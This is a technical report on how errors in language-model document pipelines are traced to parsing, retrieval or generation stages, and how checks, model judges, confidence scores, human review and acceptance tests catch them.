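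Even a successful repair doesn't always identify a single cause. In one run, an agent had to work out a customer's compensation for late deliveries. It failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows three of the changes that models proposed.

| Step | Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
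| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| 42 | Issue a different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

Changing either step 34 or step 43 could make the failed run succeed. Changing step 34 was the earliest useful repair, but changing step 43 was the most reliable. Five attempts are too few to give exact success rates, but both changes clearly helped. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause.

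Replay can also exaggerate the importance of early steps, because rerunning a harmless early step also reruns the decisive one after it (Shah, 2026, *Causal Agent Replay*). Shah therefore looks for the latest step where rerunning still changes the outcome. The method found the decisive step in an artificial three-step case, but Shah hasn't validated it on real failures.

### Planting a fault and trying to find it

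Nobody knows the true cause of most real errors, so it is hard to measure how accurate any of these methods is. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, avoided this problem by introducing the faults themselves. They tested agents running on two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, using questions from two public datasets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, that require an agent to combine facts from several searches.

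The researchers damaged the evidence at a known step and let the agent continue, so the damage affected its later searches. If the final answer was wrong, they used several diagnostic methods to try to identify the damaged step. In their larger test, they changed one fact in an otherwise relevant document. This resembles a parser misreading a number, because the passage still looks right. The table shows how often each method identified the correct step.

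| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 cases) | Fault at step 2 (51 cases) | Fault at step 3 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest step whose evidence lacks the final answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a language model to read the record | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair one step and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Repair one step and rerun the later ones | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

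The perfect score in the top row is misleading. The first search in a chain rarely finds the final answer, so the rule nearly always identifies step 1 as the source of the error, and it is right only when the error is there.

Repairing a step and rerunning the rest is poor at locating faults at step 2, probably for a similar reason. The method tries step 1 first and stops as soon as the answer is right. But rerunning everything after step 1 also replaces the damaged evidence at step 2 with a fresh search of clean documents, so the answer improves and the method attributes the error to step 1.

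Keeping the later steps avoids that problem but can hide the true cause. If an early fault led the agent to search for the wrong thing, the later evidence is still wrong after the fault is repaired. At step 2, this method found 30 of the 51 faults and the language model found 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one case, an agent had to name the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. It had to find Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the evidence at step 2, and the agent answered that the documents didn't name the president. The earliest-step rule and the method that reran the later steps both traced the error to step 1, while the language model traced it to step 3. Only the method that kept the later steps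 unchanged traced it correctly to step 2.

A separate test used cruder faults, such as empty search results or irrelevant documents. For faults at steps 2 and 3, no method traced the fault correctly more than 48 percent of the time. The agents still answered correctly after 82 to 84 percent of these faults, often because a later search made up for the damage. When the fault was a single changed fact, the agents recovered from about 70 percent of faults at the first two steps but only 27 percent at the third, when they had less chance to search again.

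These accuracy figures are probably higher than a business would get, because every method in the table was given the gold answer, which nobody has for a live question. The study also planted no faults in the answering model or in the writing of records, so it can't show which of the four views is right. But it gives reason to distrust counts of errors by stage that are made by reading records after the fact.

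### When two stages fail together

All three methods run into trouble when an error has two causes. Suppose a company tests its pipeline on 100 questions, first as it is and then with perfect substitutes for two of its parts:

| | Ordinary model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parsing | 60 right | 70 right |
| Perfect parsing | 75 right | 95 right |

If the company fixes parsing first, the fix is worth 15 questions, from 60 to 75. If it fixes the model first, fixing parsing afterward is worth 25, from 70 to 95. Neither number is wrong. A common compromise is to average over the possible orders of repair, which gives each part what economists call its Shapley value:

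parsing = (15 + 25) / 2 = 20

model = (10 + 20) / 2 = 15

The two values add up to 35, the full improvement from 60 to 95. Shah applies the same averaging to the steps in an agent's run. In an artificial case where the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed, the method gave the steps almost equal shares of the blame, 0.44 and 0.45.

The averages are useful for dividing a budget, but they don't show what happened to individual questions. Applied separately, the two repairs fix at most 25 questions between them, while together they fix 35. If neither repair spoils an answer that was already right, at least ten questions need both. The balance sheet could be such a case if the parser drops the heading "in thousands" and the model mistakenly takes the 2024 column. Perfect parsing alone would then give $3,865,000, and a perfect model working from the damaged text would give $4,210. Both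 repairs are needed to get the correct answer, $4,210,000.

Repairing two stages together can also add less than the sum of their separate gains. In *OfficeQA Pro*, better text alone added 12.5 points on average and the right pages alone added 17.5, but together they added 25.5 instead of 30. Memory can't explain much of the result, because the models answered fewer than 5 percent of the questions without documents. Averaging each repair's gain over both orders of repair attributes about 10 points to parsing and about 15 to search. However, the overlap amounts to only about six questions per agent, and there was none for Claude Opus 4.6, so whether two stages interact seems to depend partly on the model.

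Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found a much larger overlap among changes to search itself. Three changes, including adding a reranker, each improved the ranking of search results when tested alone. Together they should have raised the ranking score by 47 percent, but they raised it by only 17 percent. Levy and colleagues suggest that some of the changes did the same job, since reranking already removes many of the irrelevant results that another change was meant to remove.

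The same study found almost no such loss for faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Separate tests predicted a 28 percent gain, and the best full pipeline gained 32 percent. The effect of interactions on faithfulness fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The claim that stages always interact is therefore too strong, but a company can't assume that they don't.

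### What experiment would settle the dispute

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run the same documents through every combination of parser, retriever and answering model, including a perfect substitute for each. Three real products and one perfect substitute at each stage would make 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 4).

People can produce perfect text by correcting a transcription, and perfect retrieval by marking the passages that contain the evidence. It is harder for them to stand in for a perfect answering model, because they make mistakes too. In the Databricks test, people with the right pages answered only about half of the questions correctly. Instead, an evaluator can check whether the text that reached the model supports the gold answer, and count the question as right if it does. Sixteen of the 64 combinations would need only this check. With 500 questions, the other 48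 would require 24,000 answers.

Tracing errors to one stage is affordable. Levy and colleagues recorded about 358,000 evaluations for roughly $5,200 in computing costs, although they left out parsing. They estimated that testing all 30,720 possible combinations would cost more than $600,000. The human work is also manageable, since DocScope's annotators needed about 260 hours for their initial pass.

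Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four optional features. One feature checks the answer for gaps and searches again, and another searches the table of contents. On a five-point quality scale, the check added 0.51 points without the table-of-contents search and 0.27 with it. Chong calls this overlap between the two features' benefits suggestive, because one such result could easily arise by chance among eleven possible interactions. The study had only 24 questions, and measuring interactions takes far more data than measuring the effect of a single feature.

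The full experiment should give different results under each of the four views. If errors begin in parsing, perfect text should bring the largest gain, even with the best retriever and model. If they begin in splitting and search, supplying the right passages should bring the largest gain. If they begin in the model, many answers should stay wrong even when it has the right passages in perfect text. For records, researchers would also have to give the model all the correct values in a plain list and ask it only to fill in the schema. Any remaining errors would come from writing the output.

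Whether errors can be traced to one stage could well differ between scanned invoices and digital contracts, so each document type would need its own results. Researchers would also have to publish the outcome for every question, because readers can't tell from totals alone how many questions need repairs at two stages. For those questions, it would be wrong to name a single stage as the cause.

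## Whether automatic checks catch the errors that remain

Where an error began matters less if a company catches it before anyone uses the output. Software can check that a record has the right format, that its figures add up and that each value appears in the source document. A company can also check the model's confidence, compare the outputs of two systems, have another model judge the answer, or ask a person to review it.

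Two rates describe any such check: the share of wrong outputs it flags, and the share of correct outputs it flags by mistake. Suppose a pipeline gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones with a false alarm rate of 10 percent:

wrong answers flagged = 0.80 × 50 = 40

right answers flagged = 0.10 × 950 = 95

The check flags 135 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and misses another 10 errors. If reviewers correct all 40, they cut the number of wrong answers from 50 to 10 by reading 13.5 percent of the output. About seven flags in ten are false alarms, and that share rises as the pipeline improves. With only five wrong answers in 1,000, the same check would flag about 104 answers to find four errors.

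### Valid form

Checking the form of a record takes little effort, but it doesn't test whether the values are correct. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that form can even be misleading. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, prepared 60 cases from US consumer complaints about financial products. GLM-5.2 received the evidence for each case intact and in three damaged versions: condensed, with parts missing, and with conflicting information added. It made a decision, audited the evidence, and then went through an escalation step meant to recover from any problem.

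When the evidence was condensed, the share of valid outputs at the decision step rose from 51 to 85 percent, while the success rate fell from 51 percent to zero. An output counted as a success if it was valid and GLM-5.2 had also given a positive answer in a field called "validity_judgment". The model filled in that field itself, and nobody compared its decisions with correct ones, so the success rate doesn't show whether the decisions were right. It fell to zero because the model never gave a positive judgment in a valid output when the evidence was condensed, which may have been the right response to poor evidence.

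In the experiment, valid form was a bad guide to the quality of the evidence. A form check would have accepted 51 of 60 decisions made from condensed evidence, but only 30 of 59 made from intact evidence. Rahman doesn't establish why, but one possibility is that the model had less to write when it had less evidence.

The audit step did better. It reported the damage in all 141 valid audits of damaged evidence, though another 38 audits were invalid. The escalation step recovered none of the 112 damaged cases for which it produced valid output. As Rahman notes, a monitoring step may detect a problem without the evidence needed to fix it. Detecting a problem this way helps only if the pipeline can return to the original document or pass the case to a person. These results come from a single run of one model.

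### Rules across fields

Some fields can be checked against each other. The line items on an invoice must add up to the total, and the net amount plus tax must equal the gross amount. If a parser changes a digit in one row, the sum no longer matches. The same check also catches missing rows, which are common in long records, because 60 of a fund's 100 holdings won't add up to the fund's total value.

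Rules miss an error that affects every figure in the same way. Suppose the invented manufacturer's total liabilities of 4,210 consist of 1,610 in current liabilities and 2,600 in long-term ones. The parts still add up to the total if the parser loses the heading "in thousands" or if the model mistakenly takes every figure from the 2024 column.

A failed sum check doesn't show which figure is wrong. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-6.1 to list the shapes in 50 crowded images and state how many there were of each type. The model listed every shape correctly in 20 images, but its stated counts were wrong in 19 of those, so a rule comparing the list with the counts would have flagged 19 correct lists. For an invoice, it is therefore safer to have ordinary software add up the rows and compare the result with the printed total than with a total the model calculated.

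Bank account numbers often include check digits, which let software detect errors. To check an IBAN, the international format, software converts it into one long number, which must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. This catches any change to a single digit. But if a model copies the customer's account number into the supplier's field, the check will miss the error because that number is also valid.

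How much rules help depends on the documents. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes a system for invoices and order forms that includes arithmetic, format and checksum rules. The rules added little, because the wrong values were usually well formed and the documents had no identifiers with checksums. The researchers expect rules to help more with trade orders, which contain such identifiers.

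### Links to the source

A system can link each value to its source location on the page. Software can then check that the value is there, and a reviewer can look at one line instead of the whole document. This catches many fabrications, since an invented amount often appears nowhere on the page. It doesn't catch a figure mistakenly taken from the adjacent column, because that figure is on the page and its link may be accurate. A correctly scaled value can also cause a false alarm, for example when the page shows 4,210 in thousands and the record contains 4210000.

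The link between a value and its place in the document can also be wrong. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Quantiphi, used Gemini 3 Flash to extract values and trained a small vision-language model to locate them. The small model found the right place for 85 percent of fields on kinds of documents it had trained on, but only 59 and 70 percent on two unfamiliar kinds of forms. The researchers recommend separate confidence scores for the value and its location, because either can be right when the other is wrong. Similarly, DocScope found that most correct answers lacked complete evidence. A bad link is therefore a reason to check a value, but weak evidence that the value is wrong.

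### Confidence and selective review

If a system could identify its doubtful values, people could check only those. Three simple signs of a model's confidence are the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote, the numerical confidence score it gives when prompted, and how often it gives the same value over several runs.

Researchers usually score such signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect sign scores 1. In the OCBC study, stated confidence and agreement across five samples scored only 0.54 to 0.74. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), from the software company Perfios, reports similar results for GPT-4o on invoices, where all three signs scored between 0.69 and 0.74.

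Repeated sampling works poorly as a check because many extraction errors are systematic. A model that mistakes the net amount for the gross amount will probably do so in every sample. Token probabilities can also miss errors, because a model can assign high probability to a value it has misread from a blurred scan.

Combining these signs with evidence from the page works much better. Jin and colleagues used 34 signals, including how sharp the print was, whether OCR read the same characters, whether the value sat where that field usually appears in similar documents, and whether a second model agreed. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.91 to over 0.99. Kumar reached 0.93 with a similar mix of signals, and found that OCR signals alone did slightly better than token probabilities.

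#### The error rate against the share automated

To use a confidence score, a company picks a threshold, accepts every value above it and sends the rest to people. Two numbers describe the result:

share automated = accepted values / all values

error rate = wrong accepted values / accepted values

Lowering the threshold automates more of the work but usually lets more errors through. A company can plot the error rate against the share automated at every threshold and choose a point on the resulting curve. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that accuracy among accepted items means little without the share automated. A system that accepts only the easiest 2 percent of fields can look nearly perfect.

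Jin and colleagues set the threshold on documents with known answers, using a statistical test designed to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The table shows the share of fields their full two-model system could approve. The last column shows the share that could be approved using only the better model's stated confidence.

| Documents | At most 5% wrong | At most 10% wrong | At most 20% wrong | At most 10% wrong, stated confidence only |
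|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% | 1.6% |
| Artificial invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 7.0% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 2.9% |

The combined score allows some fields to be approved automatically, where stated confidence allows almost none. But the paper's headline range of 49 to 72 percent of fields approved is based on a limit of one error in ten approved fields, which few accounts departments would accept. With the 5 percent limit, 281 of 1,000 fields from real invoices would be approved automatically, up to 14 of them wrongly, and people would have to check the other 719.

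Much of the difficulty comes from the extraction itself. Each model got 52 to 54 percent of the real invoice fields right, so even with a perfect confidence score, at most 57 percent of either model's values could have been approved at the 5 percent limit. Both models were fairly small, and a stronger model would extract more values that could be approved.

The same arithmetic exposes a mistake in Kumar's paper, which reports 99.1 percent accuracy with 80 percent of fields automated. Only 73.3 percent of the fields in the test were right. Even if all of those were among the accepted 80 percent, accuracy would be only 73.3/80, or about 92 percent. The 99.1 percent may describe a smaller group of values with very high confidence, as the paper's abstract suggests.

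*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), from the vendor Cleanlab, describes workflows with much more automation, in which people handle only 1 to 5 percent of cases. This requires an already very accurate pipeline. If 5 percent of the values are wrong and people check 5 percent, they find every error only if the trustworthiness score ranks every wrong value below every right one.

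Confidence scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar documents. The value score in Harikrishnan and colleagues' system had an AUROC of 0.94 on familiar documents, but only 0.61 and 0.78 on the two unfamiliar forms. A supplier's new invoice design could have the same effect, and a threshold set on old invoices would then no longer guarantee its error rate. For the score that rates locations, labeling about 120 fields from the new forms recovered most of the loss, raising AUROC from 0.64 to 0.91 on one form and from 0.68 to 0.83 on the other. Labeling that many fields is practical for a common form, but probably not for every supplier.

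### Agreement between systems

Two clerks who enter the same invoice separately rarely make the same typing mistake, so comparing their entries finds most errors. Comparing the outputs of two models works less well, because models tend to make mistakes in the same places.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting the same 384 values from eight medical papers. GPT-5.2 was completely wrong on 25 values and Gemini on 21. Both were wrong on 15 of the same values, although we would expect an overlap of only one or two if their errors were independent (25 × 21 / 384 ≈ 1.4).

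A comparison would still have flagged at least ten of GPT-5.2's 25 wrong values, because Gemini got those ten right or partly right. It would also have flagged any of the other 15 where the models gave different wrong values, but the study doesn't report whether they did. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1 percent of values, but the counts in its table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3 percent. People correcting errors by choosing between the two outputs would therefore have had no fully correct option for 11.7 percent of values, rather than the 4.9 percent implied by the paper's figure.

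Agreement between models is still a useful sign that an extracted value is correct. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports 94 percent accuracy where two older models agreed on a value, compared with about 80 percent for one model alone.

Larger studies confirm that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

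These percentages don't apply directly to documents. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, while an invoice amount can be wrong in far more ways, so two models that misread it at random would almost never produce the same wrong amount. But a table also contains plausible wrong answers, such as last year's figure in the next column, and two models could easily choose the same one.

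A different model is at least a better check than the same model run twice. Shi and colleagues measured this with current models on a task that involved clicking on the right item on a screen:

| Model being checked | Misses caught by running it again | Misses caught by a different model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27% | 52% |

The comparison with a different model also flagged more items, so part of the gain requires extra review. Clicking on a screen and reading an invoice both require a model to find one item among many similar ones, though the tasks differ.

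Flagging disagreements between models for review works better than letting the models vote. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. A vote fails whenever most models make the same mistake, and it hides the dissenting answers that could have alerted a reviewer. When the two models in OCBC's system disagree, the system takes the value with the higher combined confidence score, which let it automate more fields at the same limit on errors.

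### Model judges

Written answers are harder to compare automatically, since two correct answers can use different words. Many companies therefore use a model judge to measure faithfulness. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the usual method. The judge splits the answer into separate claims, tests each one against the source, and calculates:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose an answer says that the invented manufacturer's liabilities were $4,210,000 at the end of 2025, that they were $3,865,000 a year earlier, and that they rose because of a new loan. The balance sheet supports the two figures but doesn't mention a loan, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

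The way ambiguous claims are counted can change the faithfulness score. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) instructs a judge to label each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous, and its reported score counts ambiguous claims as supported. If the judge labelled the claim about the loan ambiguous, the same answer would score a perfect 1.0.

A perfect faithfulness score also doesn't rule out omissions, because a fact missing from the answer produces no claim to test. The judge usually compares the answer with the text the model received, so it checks the generation step and can easily miss errors from parsing and retrieval. If the parser dropped "in thousands", a total of $4,210 would match the text. If search returned the wrong year's report, last year's figure would match too.

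#### How many unsupported claims judges miss

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models as judges on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A model wrote true claims and then altered them, either to contradict the decision or to add something that wasn't in it. Each judge had the full text of the decision. The table shows how often judges wrongly accepted a claim as supported.

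| Judge | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven judges | 4.3% | 15.4% |

Judges detected claims that the source contradicts much more reliably than claims that the source doesn't contain. This is a serious weakness in a check for fabrication, since an invented detail often contradicts nothing in the source. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 81 percent of all claims but accepted nearly half of those absent from the source. Gemini 3 Flash's lead may be slightly inflated, because the researchers also used it to prepare example claims for the test.

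The judges wrongly rejected only 2.2 percent of supported claims. At these average rates, if 50 of 1,000 claims were absent from the source, a judge would flag about 63 claims, 42 of them correctly, and miss the other eight absent claims. A judge would therefore do better than the check in the first example, though real errors may be harder to spot than ones written for a test.

Some of the misses are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cited only the section number of the traffic law, so the correct label was "not found", but most of the automatic judges accepted the claim based on outside knowledge of what that section covers. That might be acceptable to a lawyer, but not to an auditor who needs every statement to come from the file.

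Judges score lower on harder cases. Tamber and colleagues tested them on summaries about which detection programs had often disagreed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 84 percent for o3-mini. A vote among o3-mini and three other models scored 80 percent, lower than o3-mini alone.

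Demir and Canbaz suggest that using several judges together could reduce the risk, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But at least four judges were wrong on 158 claims, so a simple majority vote would have been right on about 95 percent of claims, slightly below the 97 percent that Gemini 3 Flash achieved alone.

Shared mistakes can also bias a comparison between products. If a judge model would have made the same mistake as the system it grades, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A company that uses one provider's model to answer and another model from that provider to judge may therefore measure an error rate that is too low.

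### Human review

Most of these checks send doubtful cases to a person, and the calculations so far are correct only if that person is always right. People in the Databricks test got about half of the questions wrong, so human reviewers can often be wrong on difficult material.

A reviewer who sees the system's answer may also trust it too much, as the junior doctors in the NYU Langone trial may have done with AI drafts. Clerks may likewise become careless when the values they approve are nearly always right.

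A model's explanations can help or mislead a reviewer. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge news summaries that people had already labeled. The models matched the original labels 86 to 89 percent of the time. Two adjudicators then reviewed disputed cases. When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set of summaries and 55 of 63 from another.

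Atasoy and colleagues conclude that many of the original labels were wrong. They may be right, since a careful second look often finds errors. But the adjudicators, two of the researchers, could see the models' reasons and the passages the models had marked. No group reviewed the same cases without this help, so the experiment can't show how many decisions came from better evidence and how many from persuasion. A company that wants to measure over-trust could have some reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's.

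When reviewers trust answers too readily, every earlier check helps less. In the first example, the check flagged 135 answers, of which 40 were wrong. If reviewers mistakenly approve a quarter of those 40, ten errors remain, in addition to the ten that the check missed. The final output then has 20 wrong answers in 1,000, twice as many as with perfect reviewers. The 95 false alarms make such mistakes more likely, because reviewers learn from them that most flags can be ignored.

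Errors that no check flags are the hardest to find. Banks already inspect samples of processed items, including automatically approved ones, and Jin and colleagues suggest using the results to keep confidence scores up to date. But small samples often miss rare errors. In the first example, 10 of the 865 unflagged answers are wrong, and a random sample of 100 has about a 29 percent chance of missing them all.

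## How a system is tested before business use

A company can run an acceptance test to decide whether to rely on a document pipeline. The company gives the system documents whose correct values it already knows, counts the errors, and compares the result with a limit it set beforehand. Published scores can't replace this test because error rates vary greatly with the documents and with how testers count errors.

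### Building the test set

The test documents should come from the company's own files. Staff list the kinds of documents the system will receive, such as digital invoices, scanned invoices and contracts, and draw documents at random within each kind. Difficult documents are usually rare, so a random sample of the whole archive would contain mostly easy ones. Staff can therefore take extra documents of the difficult kinds and correct for this when they calculate the overall error rate.

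Suppose 90 percent of a company's invoices are clean files and 10 percent are poor scans. It tests 200 clean files, of which 3 have an error, and 100 scans, of which 12 do. The raw error rate is 15/300, or 5 percent, but the rate to expect in ordinary work is:

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.55%

The separate rates also show which kinds of documents to leave to staff.

Two people independently enter the correct values for each test document, without seeing the system's output, and settle every disagreement by checking the document. Some disagreements will come from an unclear schema. If one person enters an invoice's issue date and the other enters its due date, the field needs a clearer description, and a model would probably have confused the two dates as well.

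Preparing gold answers for large schemas takes a long time. Ferguson and colleagues' annotators spent 8 hours on each SEC filing, but only about 17 minutes on each credit agreement, which has 13 fields. At those rates, one person would need about 2,400 hours to prepare 300 filings and under 90 hours for 300 credit agreements. Having a second person annotate the same documents would double both totals.

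The test set also needs questions that the documents don't answer and fields that should stay blank. Otherwise, the test doesn't penalize a system that always guesses. The best of these questions are close to something the documents do mention. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company called Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model replied that Green Fields had raised no funds that month, which a user could easily take for a fact from the files. When they asked which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium, the model answered New York because some irrelevant chunks mentioned it.

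Developers need examples to work with, so the company should split the set of test documents and hide one part from them until the system is finished. If developers adjust the prompts after seeing results on the hidden part, the company needs new documents for the final test.

### Scoring fields, stages and repeat runs

Different fields need different scoring rules because an invoice number is wrong if one character differs, but "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" can be the same borrower. Ferguson and colleagues write a scoring rule for each field into the schema. Their standard rules include exact matching for identifiers, a tolerance of 0.1 percent for amounts, and evaluation by a model for free text. For lists of records, a model first pairs each extracted item with its match in the list of correct answers, so a different order doesn't count as an error.

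A company has to choose scoring rules that suit its own work. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, a test would accept $4,213,000 for the fictional manufacturer's total liabilities, although the correct figure is $4,210,000. That difference may not matter to an analyst comparing companies, but it will matter to an accountant whose books have to balance.

The company should also save the output of each stage. If annotators mark the page that supports each gold answer, software can check whether parsing preserved the figure and whether search found the page. Developers can then rerun the failed questions with the right page supplied. This won't always identify a single cause, but it narrows down what to fix.

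Without such tests, developers get little guidance from a poor score. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on products that use language models, and 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. One of them asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of whether the source documents support an answer. The best reply was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Teams can agree on whether to withdraw a product more easily before the test, when nobody knows the score.

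Running the same test several times measures consistency. Suppose two systems each get an average of 90 out of 100 documents right per run. The first gets the same 90 right every time, while the second has a 90 percent chance of getting each document right in each run. Over five runs, the second system gets only about 59 documents right in all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The first system is easier to manage because staff can learn which documents it fails on. Repeat runs don't enlarge the sample, however, so running 60 documents five times still tests the system on only 60 documents.

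### How many documents are enough

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no errors, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the share of documents with errors at about three divided by the number tested. A company that checks 300 documents and finds no errors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such documents contain one. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, it would need to check about 3,000 documents without finding an error.

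A company that insists on a perfect test will also reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of processing 300 documents without an error. If the company allows one error, it needs about 475 documents to support the same claim, and the system's chance of passing rises only to about 31 percent. Reliably showing that a system has a low error rate takes a much larger sample than the minimum.

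When a test does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here, p is the observed error rate, n is the number of documents, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If 6 of 300 documents contain an error, the observed rate is 2 percent and the interval runs from 0.9 to 4.3 percent, so the true rate could be half or double the observed rate.

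These formulas treat every case as independent, but errors cluster within documents, so a test of 300 invoices with 50 fields each is worth less than its 15,000 fields suggest. A common correction is:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of fields, m is the number per document, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same document are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Even if ρ is 0.1, the 15,000 fields provide only about as much information as 2,500 independent ones. Similarly, testing on 300 invoices with one supplier's layout may reveal little about how the system will handle the next supplier's.

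NIST, the US standards institute, describes more elaborate statistical models in its AI 800-3 report, which also estimate how difficult each test question is. NIST tried them on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks, and reports that in many cases the statistical models measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They are most useful for comparing many language models, so a company testing one model on 300 invoices can probably use the simpler interval.

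### Setting the limit by cost

The acceptable error rate depends on what errors cost and how well people catch them. Suppose 2 percent of a company's invoices come out with an error, each error costs $200 on average, and reviewing an invoice costs $2. Without review, errors cost 0.02 × $200, or $4 per invoice. If reviewers catch a share c of the errors, reviewing every invoice pays when:

c × 0.02 × $200 > $2, or c > 0.5

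Review therefore saves money only if reviewers catch more than half of the errors. If they catch 80 percent, each $2 review avoids $3.20 in error costs, and the company gains $1.20. If they catch only 40 percent, perhaps because they have come to trust the system, each review avoids $1.60 and the company loses 40 cents.

The 2 percent rate is an estimate, and a small test leaves it very uncertain. The table shows what share of errors reviewers would have to catch at each end of the Wilson interval.

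| Errors in the test | Plausible error rate | Share to catch at the lowest rate | Share to catch at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 300 | 0.9% to 4.3% | Review can't pay | 23% |
| 20 of 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 77% | 33% |
| 60 of 3,000 | 1.6% to 2.6% | 64% | 39% |

With 300 documents, the company can't tell whether review is worth paying for at all. With 3,000, it knows that review is worth the cost if reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors. It should then measure what share they catch by mixing some invoices with known errors into their work.

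If the system can estimate the chance q that an invoice contains an error, the company can review only the invoices where q × c × $200 is more than $2. Here c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If c is 80 percent, the company would review every invoice with more than a 1.25 percent chance of an error.

A small test can underestimate the average cost of an error because it is likely to miss rare, very expensive ones. If one error in 1,000 costs $100,000, such errors add $100 to the average, but a test that finds six errors will almost certainly not include one. Companies may therefore want a person to approve every large payment, even when the system's confidence score is high.

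### Evaluation tools

Much of the software for scoring written answers builds on three research projects from 2023 and 2024: RAGAs, ARES and RAGChecker. All three use language models to judge the answers.

RAGAs, in its original form, needs no gold answers. It scores faithfulness by checking an answer's claims against the retrieved text. It scores the answer's relevance by having a model write questions that the answer would fit, then measuring how similar they are to the user's question. A third score estimates how much of the retrieved text was relevant.

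ARES corrects for the judges' mistakes. It trains small judges on artificial questions and answers made from the document collection, and then uses a few hundred human labels to adjust their totals. Suppose a judge passes 92 percent of 5,000 answers. On 200 answers that people also graded, the judge passes 91 percent and the people pass 87 percent. In its simplest form, the correction is:

92% + (87% − 91%) = 88%

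Judges can thus grade far more answers than people could, but the precision of the result still depends heavily on the 200 human grades.

RAGChecker requires gold answers. It splits both the gold answer and the system's answer into claims and checks whether each claim appears in the retrieved text. If a gold claim isn't in that text, the search missed it, and if it is in the text but not in the answer, the model left it out. A faithfulness score can't detect such omissions. Leung and colleagues consider all three tools narrower than their own list of 16 error types.

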